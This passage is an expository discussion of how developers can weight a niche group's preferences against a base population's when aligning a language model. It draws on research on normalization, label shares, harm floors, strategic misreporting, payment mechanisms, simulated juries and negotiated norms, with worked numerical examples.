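A better remedy is to use one scale for all prompts. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a normalization narrow if it rescales within each decision and broad if it uses the average range or variance over all the decisions a person might face. They prefer broad normalization, partly because narrow rules can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A, and mainly because a decision can matter more to one party than to another. Suppose users ask two questions equally often, one about inheritance and one about the layout of a letter, and the groups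 disagree on both:

| | Inheritance | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of base population's preference | 1 | 1 |
| Strength of niche group's preference | 9 | 1 |
| Narrow range scaling, base against niche | 1 against 1 | 1 against 1 |
| Broad range scaling, base against niche | 1 against 1.8 | 1 against 0.2 |

At λ = 0.4, the base population's preferred response wins on both questions under narrow scaling. Under broad scaling, the niche group's preferred response wins on inheritance, by 0.72 to 0.60, and the base population's wins on the letter, by 0.60 to 0.08. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that broad rules are harder to apply, since a person rarely knows how one option compares with all the others they might face. This is easier for a developer, because both reward models can score responses to a large sample of prompts.

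Some pipelines already compute the scale over more prompts than GRPO does. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement-learning techniques, contrasts methods that standardize within a prompt with methods that standardize across a whole batch. Whether the broader scale helps a niche group depends on which prompts are in the batch. If they all concern inheritance, the niche group's average range is 9, and its preference again counts the same as the base population's. The developer should compute the scale from the full mix of prompts both groups will rely on, not from the small set collected for the niche group.

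Broad scaling still assumes that the groups care equally on average. If the niche group cared three times as much about every prompt, the result would not change. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the developer claims for the normalization. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three claims: that the parties' stakes really are equal, that fairness requires treating them as equal, and that some common scale is necessary because there is no fact about how the stakes compare. The first claim is a guess that evidence can refute. For example, members of the niche group might make large sacrifices to get an answer that the public would barely miss.

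The appeal to fairness is stronger. Normalization prevents a group with extreme preferences from dictating every answer, and it limits what a group can gain by exaggerating. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the reply that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. This may weaken their argument about moral uncertainty, but it doesn't affect the argument about groups, because their members are people.

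Fairness in this sense can conflict with total benefit, even when a common unit is available. Peitler and Schlag describe a company that charges students $20 and adults $35 for the same product. If separate prices were banned, it would charge everyone $30. Adults would gain $18,750 in total benefit, and students would lose $7,500. On a scale where 1 is the benefit each group would get if the company sold at cost, adults would gain 0.08 and students would lose 0.19. If the groups are equally large, the ban is worse under relative utilitarianism but better when benefits are summed in dollars. Peitler and Schlag defend their result by arguing that the adults won't actually compensate the students. Someone who thinks a dollar of benefit should count the same for everyone would reject that result.

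## Who sets the weights

A common scale gives λ a definite meaning, but somebody still has to choose its value. Harsanyi argued separately for giving everyone equal weight, using a thought experiment about an impartial observer.

### An equal chance of being anyone

The observer must choose an outcome without knowing who they will turn out to be, and has the same chance of being each of the N people affected. An observer who turns out to be an observant Muslim will have that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If the observer maximizes expected utility, they will rank outcomes by

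$$W(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} v_i(x),$$

where v_i(x) is how good the observer thinks it would be to be person i, with i's tastes, if the outcome is x.

The equal chances supply only the factor 1/N in each person's weight, so the weights can still differ. When the observer imagines being person i, they take on i's preferences between lotteries. So v_i must be i's own utility function on some scale, v_i = a_i u_i + b_i, and person i's weight is a_i/N. The number a_i depends on how the observer compares i's gains with other people's.

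Suppose 20 of 100 people belong to the niche group, and the house question has only two answers, A (ordinary mortgages) and B (interest-free finance). One observer thinks the choice matters equally to everyone, so A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.2. Another thinks it matters five times as much to members of the niche group, so B scores 1.0 and wins. Both observers are impartial, since each has the same chance of being anybody. They disagree about interpersonal comparisons, which the thought experiment takes as given. Equal weights follow only if the utilities are already on a common scale, so that every a_i is 1.

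The developer must also decide who the observer might turn out to be. Suppose a community's model has 1,000 users, of whom 900 belong to the niche group. If the observer could be any of the users, equal weight per person gives a λ of 0.9, with the other 100 users as the base population. If the observer could be any member of a public of a million, λ is close to zero. Counting the whole public seems wrong for a model that the public never uses, but counting only users ignores other people whom the answers affect, such as relatives in an inheritance dispute.

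### Reasons to count some people more

If utilities are on a common scale, giving extra weight to people with more at stake counts the stakes twice, because the utilities already include them. In the 1-against-5 example, the niche group's preference for z counts for 5 because its members care five times as much, and multiplying their weight by 5 would make it count for 25. Extra weight for stakes makes sense only when the developer has normalized the difference away. If range normalization has turned both preferences into 1, a weight ratio of 5 restores the difference, but to choose that ratio the developer needs the same evidence about stakes that would have made normalization unnecessary.

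A group's greater knowledge is a better reason to trust its predictions than to favor its values. A community may well know how its members will react to an answer about inheritance. The developer can use that knowledge by adjusting μ to give the group more weight in the blended belief, while leaving λ unchanged. If the developer adjusted λ instead, the group's expertise about families would also give its members' wishes extra weight on questions where they know no more than anyone else.

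A developer might also give extra weight to a group that earlier models neglected. This is easiest to defend when the neglect still has effects, for example when the reference model rarely gives the answers the group likes. But if the developer has too few labels from the group to estimate U_N well, a higher λ magnifies the errors along with the preferences, and collecting more labels would help more. The developer also needs a way to tell when to end the extra weight.

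Finally, a community that pays for a model can reasonably expect the model to serve it, and few people would object if no one else is affected. If other people use the model or live with its effects, giving groups weight in exchange for payment is harder to defend, because what a group will pay depends on its wealth as well as on how much it cares.

### Weights that nobody announces

Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that standard fine-tuning on pooled labels sets people's weights through who is chosen for the labeling pool, so a developer ends up with a λ even without choosing one. The weights can also differ between prompts. If a religious community supplies 2% of all labels but half of the labels on religious questions, it has a lot of influence on those questions and almost none on others.

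A group's share of the labels can differ from its mixing weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary training can reproduce any weighted sum of people's utilities if the developer can adjust each person's share of the labels separately for each query. For the 1-against-5 example at λ = 0.2, the pooled model should pick y 45% of the time. Base annotators pick y 73.1% of the time and niche annotators 0.7%, so the niche group must supply 39% of the labels. If everyone's preferences were a tenth as strong, 20% would be enough. The developer must therefore know how strong the preferences are before calculating these shares.

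The rating scale affects the weights too. Suppose 25% of annotators belong to the niche group and give z five points and y one, while everyone else gives y four points and z three. The average rating is 0.25 points higher for z. If the form asks only which response is better, y wins by 75% to 25%. Averaging the ratings gives more weight to people who use the ends of the scale, whether or not they care more.

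The reference model adds another hidden weight. In the earlier house example, it gives A six times as often as B. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, λ has to reach 0.59 before the trained policy gives the two answers equally often. With β = 1, no λ is high enough, because A is still 2.2 times as frequent as B even at λ = 1, where the score excludes the base population's utility.

A group can't express a preference for an answer that annotators never see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied 15,000 participants in representative samples from five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading language models. The usual ways of collecting comparisons missed much of the disagreement because the candidate responses were too alike. Prompting a model to produce more varied candidates greatly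 improved what alignment methods could learn. If both candidates for the house question are versions of A, the niche group's labels give no information about B, whatever their weight.

### What happens when different people rate

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that involved several of these choices. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five model responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, such as toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings. Raters of the same response gave different scores in 85.3% of cases.

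Some of the disagreement followed group lines. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. (These figures come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than points on the scale.)

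Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models on equal amounts of data from contrasting groups, and GPT-4o-mini scored the models' responses. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. One possible explanation is that training changes a model less when the raters already find most responses acceptable.

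How the researchers recorded and combined the ratings made a larger difference:

| Rating scale | Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Five points | Keep every rating | **−0.242** |
| Three points | Keep every rating | −0.225 |
| Two points | Keep every rating | −0.198 |
| Five points | Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Five points | Majority vote | −0.158 |
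| Five points | Use one rater | −0.146 |
| Five points | Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the change from replacing men's ratings with women's. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The amount of data may explain part of the effect, since few responses had unanimous ratings. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because averaging also leaves one rating per response and did nearly as well as keeping them all.

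The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes a model. It can't show which model serves a group best, because GPT-4o-mini scored every model by the same standards of toxicity and emotional awareness. A conservative participant might judge the model trained on conservatives' ratings to be the more emotionally aware one.

### Multiplying a group's weight

Some researchers state the weights openly. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a developer who can afford human labels for only a fifth of the comparisons and must use a language model to predict the rest. They say the developer might favor some people because the model's predictions may be less accurate for them, or because those people may matter more to the application. For example, the developer of an educational assistant built for guided practice might favor students who like Socratic questions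 over students who want short answers.

The second reason leads to an explicit multiplier, γ. If m of the N people in the population belong to the target group, the weights are

$$w_{\text{member}} = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma m + (N-m)}, \qquad w_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{\gamma m + (N-m)}.$$

Each member therefore counts γ times as much as a non-member. This is the per-head ratio calculated earlier for a niche group inside the base population, so λ = 0.2 for a group of 1,000 in a population of a million is equivalent to γ = 251. The size of the concession would be much easier to see if developers announced γ instead of λ.

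In this scheme the weights apply to the accuracy of each person's training labels, not to how much they like the model's answers. A second parameter, ρ, controls how strongly the developer favors people whose labels are currently inaccurate. At ρ = 1 it has no effect, and the developer can favor these people more by lowering it.

Ding and colleagues tested the scheme on synthetic user profiles, using a random tenth of them as the target group. At ρ = 1, raising γ from 1 to 2 increased the group's label accuracy by 9 to 10 percentage points but lowered both average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-off tenth. At γ = 2, the group had only 18% of the total weight but received more than a third of the human labels. The method ranks all possible queries by expected gain times weight and collects human labels for those at the top, so doubling the group's weight moves many of its queries above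 the cutoff at once.

Lowering ρ to −5 limited the side effects. The target group still gained about 4 points compared with equal weights at ρ = 1, and the average fell by only 0.1 to 0.2.

These large shifts in label accuracy almost disappeared after training. In the two collections where the researchers trained policies under four combinations of γ and ρ, each measure of how well the policy predicted people's preferences varied by at most 0.13 points. In the same collections, the method's advantage over choosing queries at random was at least 0.37 points. A developer who promises a community extra weight in data collection should therefore check whether that weight changes the finished model.

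### Floors on harm

Instead of raising a group's weight in advance, a developer can limit how much anyone may lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximize a weighted sum of people's welfare, Σ w_n U_n, on the condition that each person's welfare U_n stays above a floor b_n. They prove that the resulting policy also maximizes

$$\sum_n (w_n+\eta_n)\,U_n,$$

where η_n is zero unless person n is exactly at their floor. The floor thus acts as extra weight for the people it protects, and the procedure works out how much.

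For example, take the 1-against-5 case at λ = 0.1 and measure welfare relative to a coin flip between y and z. The weighted sum favors y. If the model always gives y, the base population gains 0.5 and the niche group loses 2.5. If the developer sets a floor of −0.5 for the niche group, the model can give y at most 60% of the time. The matching η is 0.08, which raises the niche group's weight from 0.1 to 0.18, or to one sixth after the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. At that weight y and z tie, so the sum alone would permit any mixture of them, and the floor sets the share of y at 60%.

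A floor of zero, under which nobody does worse than with a coin flip, means the same thing on any scale, because tripling a person's utilities can't turn a gain into a loss. A floor of −0.5 depends on the scale, and so does the sum that the developer maximizes above the floor, whatever the floor is.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied floors to the preferences of 2,387 annotators from Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset. The floors removed the losses that some annotators suffered even under the policy with the highest total welfare, but tighter floors lowered average welfare more. Most of this reduction came from a small number of people whose floors were binding. Removing one of these people from the data would have made everyone else better off.

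Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on why those few people lose so much. A floor is easy to defend if they belong to a community that the standard answers insult, but it would equally protect someone who enjoys insulting answers. The researchers also study a softer rule, under which a person must accept a loss if the gain to society is large enough relative to that loss.

The paper acknowledges that parameters such as floors and weights "concentrate power in whoever sets them". It adds that standard training already distributes harm without making anyone's choice visible, and it leaves open who should decide.

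### Why groups may misreport

Announcing how the weights work also makes it easier for people to exploit them by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the developer sets λ at 0.6 for the house question. With honest reports, C (the answer that covers both kinds of finance) scores 0.64, B scores 0.60 and A scores 0.40. If the niche group claims that C is worth only 0.2 to it instead of 0.6, C's score drops to 0.40 and B wins. The niche group's actual utility rises from 0.6 to 1.0, while the base population's falls from 0.7 to 0. Range normalization doesn't prevent this, because the false report still runs from 0 to 1.

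Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, prove that opportunities to gain by misreporting are common. They consider a company that trains one model for several groups by maximizing a weighted sum of the groups' rewards minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Each group reports its size and its reward function. A group that gives even its least favorite response a positive reward can always gain by reporting a lower reward for that response, whatever the other groups do. A group can also exaggerate its size. In tests with Llama 2 models, a group benefited from exaggerating either its size or its differences from the other group.

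Pooled labels create a similar incentive. An annotator who honestly picks y 73% of the time could pull the model further towards y by picking it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under the Bradley–Terry model, exaggerating one's preferences further always helps, however much one already exaggerates. Annotators on an hourly wage may not bother, but an organized community that supplies its own dataset has more to gain.

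### Payments and strategyproof rules

Payments can remove the incentive to misreport preferences. In the scheme that Sun and colleagues adapt from auction theory, each group pays for the loss it causes the others by taking part. Suppose eight people prefer y by 1 unit each and two prefer z by 5 units each. The totals are 8 and 10, so the model gives z. Without the two, it would have given y, so they pay the 8 units that the others lose and keep a net gain of 2. If they really preferred z by only 3 units each, they could still get z by claiming 5, but they would pay 8 for a gain of 6. The two therefore do best by reporting their true preferences, whatever the others report.

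The method works because the objective is a sum, so it doesn't extend to Nash welfare or max–min. This is a practical argument for linear mixing that doesn't depend on Harsanyi's theorem. But the method assumes that a unit of utility is worth the same amount of money to every group, which favors the rich. It also requires one extra training run per group to find out what the model would have been without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest that the developer could either reuse checkpoints from the main run, which weakens the guarantee of honesty, or stop the extra runs early, in which case the developer may end up paying some of the groups.

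Other rules keep people honest without money by ignoring how strongly they feel. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this holds for any procedure that settles each query by a vote in which extra support for a response never makes it less likely. One example is the random dictatorship described earlier. They calculated how much total welfare that rule loses compared with the best possible policy:

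| Decisions about | Welfare lost | Average gap between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points |

The loss is larger where people are more evenly divided. For chatbot responses, securing honest reports reduces achievable welfare by about a quarter, although this figure depends on using choice noise as the common scale. A developer who can verify group sizes and collect labels from people with no reason to lie may do better with a weighted sum.

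### Developers, communities and juries

Developers usually set the weights now. They have the data, and they can test whether a weight has the effect they intended. Ali and colleagues object that a few developers defining the norms may leave out the views of underrepresented people, and recommend regular audits of which groups dominate the data.

Letting the niche group choose is reasonable when only its members use the model and are affected by it. If others are affected, the group has a strong incentive to ask for λ = 1. It may also be unclear who speaks for the group. Within the groups that Ali and colleagues compared, agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so anyone negotiating for one of these groups would have misrepresented many of its members.

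A developer can also consult the public. Community Alignment, a publicly available dataset, contains 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the largest and most representative dataset of its kind. It gives developers much better information about what people want, but the annotators were asked which answers they preferred, not how much each group should count, so a developer who trains on the dataset still sets the weights.

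*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a procedure in which simulated jurors vote on a model's answers. The developer first fits a small set of shared reward functions to many people's choices, then models each person by the weight they put on each function. For each question, the language model drafts several answers, a jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As opinions change, new participants answer a few questions and join the pool. The developer has to fit only their weights, which takes little compute.

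Each juror contributes only a ranking, and multiplying a juror's utilities by a positive number doesn't change that ranking. So the procedure doesn't need λ or a common scale between jurors. A group's share of jury seats replaces λ, but a group with a fifth of the seats may have more or less than a fifth of the influence.

Freedman tested this with simulated people whose values were meant to resemble those of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. On a question about gender equality, each period's jury favored a different answer, and its favorite was the same under all four voting rules. A mixed jury with equal numbers from each period usually chose the 16th-century favorite under plurality or instant-runoff voting, and the 20th-century favorite under Borda or Copeland. The 16th-century jurors agreed closely with one another, which helps their favorite under rules that depend on first choices.

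The example covers only three questions, and Freedman assumed the values of the simulated people. Still, it illustrates that power lies with whoever chooses the jurors, the draft answers and the voting rule. Here the voting rule alone decided which century's values won. Outsiders can inspect these choices and rerun the vote with different ones, which is an advantage over a single pooled reward model. However, the jurors are statistical models of people who never saw the question or heard each other's arguments, so the result has less authority than a real jury's verdict.

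### Negotiated norms instead of weights

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating alignment with many people as the satisfaction of their combined preferences, so a better way to choose λ would not resolve their objection. They argue that a combined preference may not reflect what is good for people or what is morally acceptable, that people have reasons to misreport their preferences, and that one overall ranking fits poorly with the many different uses of AI. They also want a method that respects people as separate individuals. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain for the base population justifies any loss to the niche group, even if its members never agreed to the exchange.

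As an alternative, they propose that the people affected by a system negotiate norms for each role it plays. This draws on contractualism, the view that rules are legitimate if the people who must live under them could all agree to them. Developers would train a model to meet those norms instead of maximizing a blend of preferences.

For the house question, the two groups might agree that a general assistant should by default explain both kinds of finance and attribute religious claims to their tradition (C), but give the interest-free answer to a user who asks for religious advice (B). Neither group has to accept that its losses are worth a fifth or four fifths of the other's. An actual agreement also has an authority that inferred preferences lack.

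Negotiation has its own version of the weighting problem, because someone has to decide who takes part and what the model does if talks fail. If the default is the existing general model, the base population can wait, and the niche group has to accept what it is offered. If every participant has a veto, a few people with unusual demands can make the outcome much worse for everyone else, as the few annotators at their floors did. An agreed standard will also leave gaps. A rule that the assistant must explain both kinds of finance doesn't settle which comes first or how much space each gets. A developer who fills such gaps by asking annotators which version they prefer is choosing weights again.
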